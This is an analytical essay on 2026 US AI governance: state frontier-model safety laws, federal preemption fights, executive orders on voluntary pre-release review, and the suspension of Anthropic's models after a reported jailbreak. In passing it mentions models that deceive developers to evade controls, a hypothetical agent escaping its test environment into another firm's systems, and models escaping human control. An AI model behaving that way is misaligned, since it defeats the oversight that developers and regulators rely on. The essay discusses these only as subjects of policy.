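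New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version barred a developer from releasing a model it had itself found to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which MultiState summarized as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. Fines could reach $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it, a common way for New York governors to change a bill without vetoing it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, which relied on a law firm's account.

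Hochul's amendments replaced most of the act with California's language, often word for word. They weakened the bill by removing the ban on releasing dangerous models and cutting the top fine to $3 million. But they also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, required large developers to register with it and pay its costs, and let it write further rules on reporting and disclosure. Illinois then adopted the same template and added audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) observed.

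### What the three laws require

The table compares California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *S. 8828* (which contains the amended RAISE Act) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (usually known as SB 315).

| Subject | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
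| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; academic research at the state's universities is exempt | Same thresholds |
| Catastrophic risk | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same | Same |
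| What developers publish | Large developers: a safety framework. All: a transparency report with each new model | Same, but the framework must go into detail | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
| What large developers report in confidence | Summaries of risks from models used in-house, normally every three months | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours in imminent danger |
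| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who work on the risk of safety incidents | No provision | Similar protection, plus cover for any employee who reports a violation in good faith |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office can fine developers that fail to register | Attorney general; the agency can fine developers that fail to register |
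| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year for large developers |

The definition of catastrophic risk also requires the incident to involve a frontier model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes human control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. It would not cover a chatbot that harmed hundreds of users one at a time, or a model that a hacker closely directed in an attack on a power grid.

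A safety framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages models that it uses only in-house. The developer chooses its own thresholds and precautions but must follow them once it has published them. A large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. The developer may lower its standards, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

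John Bailey supports this approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The drawback is that developers that promise less can comply more easily.

The laws define critical safety incidents more narrowly than the name suggests. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts only if it kills or injures someone. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke out of its testing environment and into another company's computers without hurting anyone, its developer might not have to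 report it.

California's whistleblower rules are strong for the few people they cover. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made a report. An engineer whose job does not involve safety incidents has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Everyone at a developer in New York has to rely on that state's general law, which already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public.

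*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Illinois audit goes a significant step beyond the other two laws. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, examines internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own framework. The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is good enough to prevent a disaster.

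Each law also allows for future federal rules. California and New York can let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's own. In Illinois, a federal standard can replace the whole act if it includes comparable audits.

California bars its cities and counties from regulating frontier developers on catastrophic risk, and Illinois bars its local governments from regulating frontier models. Legislators in both states have therefore imposed the kind of limit on local governments that many state lawmakers do not want Congress to impose on states. They could reply that they set rules of their own at the same time, which Republicans in Congress did not do when they proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025.

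### Laws on how people use AI

Most state AI laws concern how people and businesses use AI, and both parties have passed them. Companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, drew the most legislative activity in 2026. According to Tech Policy Press (2026), legislators introduced more than 100 bills on them, and six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed companion-chatbot or similar laws. Other state laws restrict AI in mental health care, require disclosure of AI-generated content or punish the making of sexual deepfakes. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), written for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, treats state policies as evidence of what Americans want. The chatbot laws fit that interpretation better than the three frontier-model laws, which all came from states with Democratic governors.

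In 2024 Colorado passed one of the broadest early state AI laws. It covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and required the companies that build and use them to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026, as AI Governance Handbook's *US State Laws* (2026) recorded, and then narrowed it in 2026. In August the state's attorney general proposed rules to "clarify and implement" it. The law firm Proskauer told businesses that the law should feel different if they had thought most state AI regulation irrelevant to them.

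The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids anyone to build or use AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, discriminate unlawfully or produce sexual images of children. Because the law requires intent, a company does not break it if its hiring software accidentally puts one group at a disadvantage, whereas Colorado's original law covered such accidents. Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the act, and a company gets 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue.

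The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits Trump's December 2025 order with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. The timing makes this doubtful for Colorado and Texas. Colorado had already postponed its law in August 2025. Texas enacted its law six months before the order, and its legislature's next regular session was not until 2027.

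### What a state experiment can show

States can test laws on the use of AI much as Brandeis imagined. Researchers could compare hiring in states with and without a rule on discrimination by software. They could also test the claim in R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* that Nevada and Illinois endangered lives by effectively banning AI mental health care during a shortage of therapists. If the claim is right, people in those states should be going without care more often than people in similar states, and other legislatures can avoid the mistake.

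Laws on frontier AI are harder to test this way. A handful of companies release the same models across the country, so a precaution a developer adopts to satisfy California also protects people in Ohio. That leaves researchers with no unaffected state for comparison. Catastrophes are also so rare that no state could easily show its law had prevented one.

The three states can still compare procedures. If auditors in Illinois find broken promises that nobody noticed in California, other states would have a good reason to require audits. New York's 72-hour deadline may bring earlier warnings than California's 15 days, or it may only make reports less detailed. The states can also compare whether an emergency agency or a financial regulator handles the reports better.

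*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A law that produces information lets a legislature act now and decide on stricter rules later. The report is not a detached assessment, because one of its thirteen writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the California expert group that proposed "trust but verify" and now works at Anthropic, which SB 53 regulates.

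The evidence will come slowly, and the public will see only part of it. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and will publish anonymized summaries instead. California's yearly summaries begin in January 2027, New York's in January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Officials could learn from one another sooner if they shared the confidential reports. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggested that they use a platform that already serves financial regulators.

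So far, the states have learned mostly by borrowing and revising each other's text. California dropped liability provisions after the veto of SB 1047, New York adopted California's language with a shorter deadline, and Illinois added audits. Obernolte and Trahan then drew on all of this for their federal draft. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three states' laws.

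That agreement may mean that lawmakers have found a good rule, or that they copied the one text a governor had already been willing to sign. No state has tried licensing frontier models or making their developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so the states have tested only a narrow range of possible laws.

### The objection that states lack expertise

Critics doubt that state officials can judge the most advanced models, and the timing of New York's hiring lends that doubt some support. Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire at the state's AI office in September 2026, little more than three months before the RAISE Act takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

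Supporters can answer that the present laws require little technical judgment from a state. An official can tell whether a company has published a framework or missed a deadline without knowing how to test a model on virology. Since 2017, New York's Department of Financial Services has required banks and insurers to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, so it has experience handling such reports. In Illinois, the auditors will do much of the harder checking, and both states charge large developers for the cost of running the system.

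States are also adding staff. On 17 November, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Michael Chen, another of the *Trust but Verify* writers, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives that state's incident reports.

This answer is weaker when a case depends on technical facts. To fine a developer for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, an attorney general has to show that the statement was materially false, and the developer can reply that it spoke reasonably and in good faith. A state with no one who can examine the model will struggle to win that argument. Ziosi accepts that California needs a stronger network of people and organizations that can evaluate models.

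Governors also want powers that would require much more expertise than checking a filing date. On 18 November 2026 Newsom proposed giving California emergency authority to shut down AI systems. His plan also includes baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Hochul has said that New York could require a "kill switch", Spangler reported. An official who orders a shutdown has to decide, probably within hours and against the developer's advice, that a model is too dangerous to leave running.

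### The objection that a few states would govern everyone

Many of the models people use in Ohio come from companies that follow California's law, even though Ohioans cannot vote for California's legislators. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects California, New York and Illinois to shape national policy because their economies are large and many frontier developers are likely to follow the strictest common standard. New York's law applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, which probably means nearly all of them. State laws can also affect companies far below their thresholds. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, warned in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that rules on the largest models still affect startups that build products on them.

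Supporters of state AI laws rarely deny that these laws affect people in other states, who cannot vote for the legislators who pass them. Newsom presents California's rules as a model for the country, and OpenAI, which had opposed similar bills, endorsed the Illinois bill as an example of the "reverse federalism" it promotes. Supporters argue that someone will set the rules anyway. Without state laws, executives at a few companies would decide what precautions are enough for people in Ohio, who cannot vote for those executives either. Congress, where Ohio is represented, can replace the state laws whenever it agrees on an alternative.

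The defense is strongest for disclosure laws. People in Ohio can read a safety framework that a company publishes for California, and they lose no access to any model because of it. Companies may pass the cost of complying on to customers everywhere, but for those with more than $500 million in revenue, it is unlikely to change prices much.

A shutdown power would be different, because if California ordered a developer to turn off a model, users in every state could lose it. A state that disagreed would have to ask Congress or the courts for help. California could limit the order to users within its borders, but a model capable of a major cyberattack would threaten Californians just as much if it kept running in Nevada.

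## The case for one national standard with few duties

Defenders of state AI laws concede that a rule written in California affects people in Ohio. Their opponents think this is reason enough for Congress to take over. They argue that an AI model crosses state lines whenever someone uses it, so a single, short federal rulebook should govern it. President Trump holds this view, as do Senator Ted Cruz, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, many technology companies and free-market think tanks such as TechFreedom, R Street and the Cato Institute.

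Supporters of a single national AI standard disagree about how many duties it should impose. OpenAI asks for a national law that would require yearly audits and federal tests. Trump wants a "minimally burdensome national standard" and would rather have existing agencies apply existing law.

### Fifty rulebooks, China and the laws already on the books

In his order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump argued that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups." A large company can spread its legal costs over hundreds of millions of users, while a company of ten people may have to stay out of some states. State rules would then protect the large companies that many legislators want to restrain.

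Trump has also warned that "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules," a remark the law firm Morrison Foerster quoted in its account of the order.

Another argument is competition with China. "There's only going to be one winner here," Trump said when signing the order, and he expected it to be either the United States or China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States*. On that view, anything that slows American developers helps Chinese ones.

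Supporters add that most of the harms people fear from AI are already illegal, a point Cruz made at the 2025 Senate hearing. A year later, Attorney General Todd Blanche said of new AI laws, "We don't need it" (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*).

The start-up argument is strongest against laws on how businesses use AI, such as Colorado's original law on discrimination, which could apply to an ordinary employer. It is weaker against the three state laws on frontier models, which put their heavier duties only on the largest developers. None of the three requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, though Trump spoke at the signing of companies needing "50 different approvals from 50 different states." How much differing state laws cost is disputed.

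The China argument depends on how much a given rule slows developers down. A shutdown order could delay a developer by months, but publishing a safety framework takes very little work if the developer has already written one, as several had before California required it.

Another gap in existing law is that it mostly punishes people after the harm and rarely requires developers to look for dangers beforehand or tell anyone what they found. This matters more for an accident that kills thousands of people than for fraud, where victims can sue and prosecutors can deter future offenders.

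### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, by a single vote, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws specifically about AI. The bill contained no federal AI rules to replace them. Supporters wanted to give Congress time to write some and to keep states from setting their own in the meantime.

They chose the budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority. But Senate rules restrict such bills to taxes and spending. Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a funding condition, which would have required states to refrain from regulating AI if they wanted a share of a new federal fund.

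Republicans were already divided over the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove it. Senator Marsha Blackburn's state, Tennessee, had recently passed a law against using AI to copy musicians' voices. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that had exceptions for such laws and for child safety, but abandoned it after deciding that the exceptions were too weak.

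On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. Still, supporters had failed to find 50 votes for a ban on state laws with no federal standard to replace them, even though their own party controlled the Senate.

### The defense bill

That November, Trump tried to revive the idea, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard." House Republican leaders considered adding some form of moratorium to the defense bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so members often attach unrelated measures that would have trouble passing on their own.

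A coalition of technology companies lobbied for the addition, with support from David Sacks at the White House. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025), but said leaders were still looking for another. A defense bill still needs Democratic votes in the Senate, and senators had rejected a moratorium almost unanimously five months earlier.

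Nine days later Trump signed the executive order. The White House had written a draft in November, while the defense bill was still under negotiation, so the order was only partly the response to the failure in Congress that McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026) describes. Trump held the draft back after it leaked and members of Congress, including Republicans, objected. The final version lists subjects to leave to the states. Morrison Foerster noted that the draft had no such list.

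### What the December order set in motion

Trump told federal agencies to make state AI laws harder for states to keep. He directed the attorney general to challenge the laws in court, and the Commerce Department to name the worst ones and withhold money from the states that had them. Two independent commissions were to look for ways federal law might override them.

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, within the 30 days Trump had allowed. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the task force was slow to sue partly because it expected the Commerce Department to pick the targets. In April it joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law, and the state agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May.

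The order's supporters can fairly claim some credit for that. But Polis had doubted the law since signing it in 2024, and the suit probably sped up a retreat that had begun with the 2025 postponement. Jung (2026), a lawyer at TechFreedom who favors federal authority over AI, nonetheless doubts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that litigation can do much more. Each suit deals with one law, and in Colorado the department could rely on a private company to bring the case.

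The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish its list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include at least laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. The second category could affect California, New York and Illinois, whose frontier laws are mostly disclosure rules. Commerce could also use the list to praise state laws that help innovation.

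Commerce missed the deadline and had still not published the list in late June, when Jung wrote. Broadband Breakfast's 29 November review of the year's federal attempts, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), mentions no list either. The department may have found the work difficult. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) pointed out that agencies had little time to devise novel policies that would survive in court. The delay may also have been political, since an honest list might include laws that Republican legislatures had passed.

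The delay has held up other parts of the order. Trump told Commerce to make states on the list ineligible for "non-deployment" money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, a $42.45 billion fund for internet connections. That money is what remains after a state has paid to build its networks. In June, Arielle Roth, who runs the program, told a House subcommittee that guidance on about $20 billion in delayed funds would come "this summer," according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

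In early September, Roth's agency said that some of the remaining $21 billion would go to homes and businesses still without service. Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* that further guidance on non-deployment money was not coming right away. Without a list of onerous laws, Commerce has no published basis for excluding any state.

Trump also told every agency to consider attaching a similar condition to its discretionary grants. A state that already had an objectionable law could qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money. The courts would have to decide whether agencies may attach such conditions without permission from Congress.

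A state waiting for hundreds of millions of dollars has reason to be careful, even if nobody carries out the threat. But the threat did not stop states from legislating. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported for the Associated Press that by June states were "increasingly" regulating AI. Their bills were narrower than before, which Levy attributed to earlier vetoes and objections by governors.

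Private pressure on Republican legislators, as in Utah and Florida, seems to have achieved more than formal measures. Axios described the White House's calls to lawmakers as a "whack-a-mole approach" that took the place of a federal policy. Such pressure works best in Republican-controlled states, so it poses little threat to the three frontier laws.

### The theory that honest AI preempts state law

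The FTC, which enforces the federal ban on deceiving consumers, had the most inventive assignment. The theory was that if a state barred an AI system from treating groups differently, and the developer complied by making the system's answers less accurate, the developer would be deceiving users under federal law. Federal law would then override the state's.

The commission also missed the March deadline. On 1 July it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed statement. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), a law firm, the commission would pursue companies that secretly bend their systems' answers toward goals that users did not ask for, including ideological ones. On preemption, the FTC's main example was Colorado's AI Act, which it said "appears to coerce companies" into changing what their models produce. Polis had signed the replacement for that act seven weeks earlier.

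By the end of November the statement was still a proposal. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, had told the commission that the agency "does not have the authority to preempt state law." Even a final statement would only be the commission's reading of its statute, which judges need not accept.

The order also directs the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state rules. This is the part of the order most directly aimed at the subject of the frontier laws. But the commission's 90 days begin only when Commerce publishes its list.

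### What Trump left to the states

The order's exemptions for child safety, data centers and state purchasing, to which Trump's advisers could add "other topics," appear only in the section where he told them to draft a proposal for Congress. They do not limit the Litigation Task Force or the Commerce Department, so the Justice Department could still challenge a child-safety law in court. In August it filed in support of xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" software, which makes fake nude pictures of real people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

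### The legislative framework of March 2026

The White House released its four-page proposal to Congress on 20 March 2026. Axios described it as "more a list of priorities than a concrete, prescriptive plan." The White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens but keep some state laws that apply to everyone, such as general rules on fraud. It also advised against creating a new AI regulator. Existing agencies would each deal with AI in their own field, and industry would lead on standards, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) explained.

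Other recommendations covered children, electricity costs, copyright, censorship and worker training. They gave members who disliked preemption something to vote for, which the 2025 moratorium had not done.

Technology companies praised the framework. It would preempt state laws on developers' liability and shield developers from some lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). These provisions are in tension with the claim that existing law already covers most harms. Much of that law works through lawsuits, often under state law, so people harmed by a shielded developer would have less of it to rely on. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems."

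Congress had not enacted the framework by December. The framework needed Democratic votes, and Democrats had little reason to give up state laws in return for so few federal duties. House Republicans took up data privacy first. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan then published in June put more duties on developers than the White House had asked for.

### Republicans against preemption

Republican objections to preemption come partly from a belief that states should govern themselves. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, warned in *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far* that the December order's effect on federalism would depend on how officials read vague words such as "onerous." Republicans who object when a Democratic president overrides Texas would struggle to justify supporting a Republican president who overrides California.

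Many also distrust the companies that would benefit. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who wanted an AI law of his own, have argued that preemption would reward large technology firms at the expense of families. Voters gave them further reason to worry. In the 2026 campaign, candidates from both parties raised concerns about AI taking jobs, data centers pushing up electricity bills and chatbots harming children, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026).

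Blackburn objected to blocking state protections before Congress had passed federal ones on children's safety and privacy. In March 2026 she released a draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would create federal protections and preempt state laws that conflict with its provisions. Blackburn said she wanted "to solve the patchwork of state laws." But the draft would also impose a duty of care on AI developers, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to users.

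Blackburn's draft is best understood as a counter-offer to the White House framework, in which companies get one national standard and accept real obligations in return. It carries out the framework's call for preemption, but its duty of care would expose developers to the kind of liability that the White House wanted to limit. Morgan Lewis nonetheless considered the draft the clearest example of how Congress might turn the framework into law.

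Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, have tried a less direct approach. Their Future of AI Innovation Act would write CAISI into law and have it help agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung thinks this could let federal agencies take over the whole field of AI regulation and so displace state laws without an express preemption clause. That seems optimistic because, although courts sometimes infer preemption from extensive federal regulation, voluntary advice gives them little basis for doing so.

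Some Democrats wanted to repeal the December order. In March 2026, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia and several House colleagues introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, which would do so, ending the Litigation Task Force and the threat to broadband money. The bill would not settle which rules should apply to AI, and Trump would almost certainly veto it.

Even industry support for preemption has weakened. Jung noted that Anthropic now wants any preemption "construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority."

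### A veto without a majority

Since the November elections, supporters of a light national standard can stop bills but not pass them. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that this could still produce a good law. Many members of the new Congress want heavy regulation, but Trump can veto it, so a modest bill that deals with the main concerns may be the only kind that both Congress and Trump would accept.

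If the two sides fail to agree, supporters of a single rulebook lose more than Democrats do. Without a federal statute, the California law stays in force and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on schedule. Democrats can live with that, and Trump cannot change it with a veto. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan published a revised outline of the leading House bill under which stronger state laws would survive, Broadband Breakfast reported. That version would give supporters of a single rulebook a national standard that any state could exceed.

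## The case for voluntary review led by the White House

While Congress argued about preemption in 2026, the White House began arranging to examine the most capable models before their public release. President Trump did this by asking developers to cooperate, without a new statute. In June he ordered agencies to set up a system for early access, and in September he had six companies promise better internal controls. Supporters of this approach think the executive branch can review advanced models better than a licensing agency could.

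Supporters argue, in part, that the White House can act faster than lawmakers or regulators. Statutes and regulations can take years, while developers release new models several times a year. A president can give agencies new instructions on the day a threat appears and change them a week later if they turn out badly.

Supporters also point to the government's secret knowledge. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, has a good idea of which American systems are weak and what foreign hackers are attempting. Its officials can use that knowledge to judge how much damage a model could do, but they could not write it into a public rule without revealing it to the hackers.

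Voluntary review also encourages cooperation, because a developer that keeps control of its release date has little to lose by letting officials test a model early. In May 2026 the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, took up a proposal by Dean Ball, who had helped write the AI Action Plan, and Kevin Frazier. Companies would give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, access to models with new abilities a few weeks before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had allowed such tests since 2024, so the proposal needed no new law. The institute opposed anything stronger, arguing that a "regulatory choke point" would "inevitably become a tool of political power" for later administrations.

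### What Trump ordered on 2 June

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from former AI czar David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump worried that the policy might weaken America's technological lead (PBS, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

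The order Trump signed on 2 June cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quoted Politico's view that this was the AI industry's "latest victory" over federal oversight. But a commentator in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* thought that the text had otherwise barely changed and that the officials who worried about safety had won.

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to "covered frontier models," a category that depends on how well a model can hack. The NSA's director decides which models qualify based on classified tests, after consulting other officials. Because the tests are secret, a developer has to ask whether its model is covered. It doesn't have to ask under the state laws, which use a computing threshold. A small model could qualify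 under the order if it had unusual hacking skill, but a model that hacked poorly would not, even if it gave expert help with a biological weapon.

The order sets out a sequence for developers who want to take part:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model under development qualifies.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners." Officials have to protect the company's secrets.
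3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

Voluntary review is meant to give defenders a head start. If officials and power companies get a model that finds unknown software flaws before criminals have it, they can repair some of the flaws that criminals would otherwise find.

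The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although PBS and the law firm King & Spalding described it as a period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before everyone else. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, published in the national-security law journal Just Security, J. Benton Heath noted that a developer and the government could in principle keep a model within that group indefinitely.

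Trump also gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form a security clearinghouse with willing AI companies and infrastructure operators. The NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency help run it. Its staff are to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm which flaws are real, and decide which repairs to release first. The Department of Homeland Security received a separate instruction to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

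Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under a later clause, the order gives no one a right enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to sue if officials kept them waiting.

Google and Anthropic welcomed the order, according to an AFP story in Aletihad (2026). Even Merve Hickok, who criticized the order's lack of accountability, conceded in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that few people would object to better federal cybersecurity on its own.

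Some critics thought the order too weak. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Matthew Ferren called it a good start that needed stronger policy behind it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* praised the plan for a government test to determine when a model had become dangerous, since any mandatory system would need one. But it regretted that Trump had ruled out a mandatory system.

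### Anthropic's models go offline

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model for general use. Government officials soon learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, which they believed would let anyone use Fable's hacking capabilities. Amazon apparently reported the jailbreak, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic and the government disagreed about the flaw, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes it as "perceived".

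On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Few online services know their users' nationalities, and Anthropic said it had to "abruptly disable" both models for all customers to comply.

An official told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the directive, which roughly fits that estimate.

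The episode supports the argument about speed. Commerce acted three days after the launch, whereas no bill giving officials a similar power had passed by December. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defended the controls as a way of keeping the models from foreign adversaries such as China. But the directive also cut off the American companies that were using the models to find their own weaknesses, the kind of user that Trump had wanted to help ten days earlier.

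The episode is awkward for the argument about cooperation, because officials turned to compulsion after Anthropic refused their request. But the voluntary system did not exist yet. Agencies had until 1 August to produce the classified tests and the framework, so in June there was no agreed procedure for Anthropic to follow or threshold for officials to apply. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban "chaotic" and suggested it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

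Many people also doubted the government's motives because the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court. It had been trying since February to label the company a "supply chain risk," after Anthropic sought limits on the military's use of its models. Officials may have had good security reasons for acting in June, but they published no test result that would let outsiders judge whether they acted because the model was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

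### OpenAI waits

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. The company said the government had asked for this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. Both statements appear in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August article by Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

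OpenAI complied without a published order, and Conner argues that it did so because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The timing makes that plausible, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) also describes OpenAI as acting under pressure. But OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree. It had just called for federal pre-release tests in its own blueprint, and a twelve-day delay probably harmed it less than a public fight would have.

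Stratfor, which assesses political risk for businesses, warned that such limits could slow American developers and help their Chinese rivals, an argument the administration itself makes against regulation. But twelve days is a short delay, and much would depend on whether later delays were longer.

Uncertainty may trouble companies more than delay. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by the end of June some people in the industry wished for a return to Biden-style regulation. Companies could at least tell from Biden's order what they had to do.

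### Seven pages that the public cannot read

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would begin using them. Only participating companies would learn the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, which named Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia.

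Developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, were largely absent from the preview. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework's text. Leaving out open-source developers is unfair to smaller developers and odd from a security standpoint. Anthropic could switch Fable off in an evening, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, so review before release matters more for open models than for closed ones.

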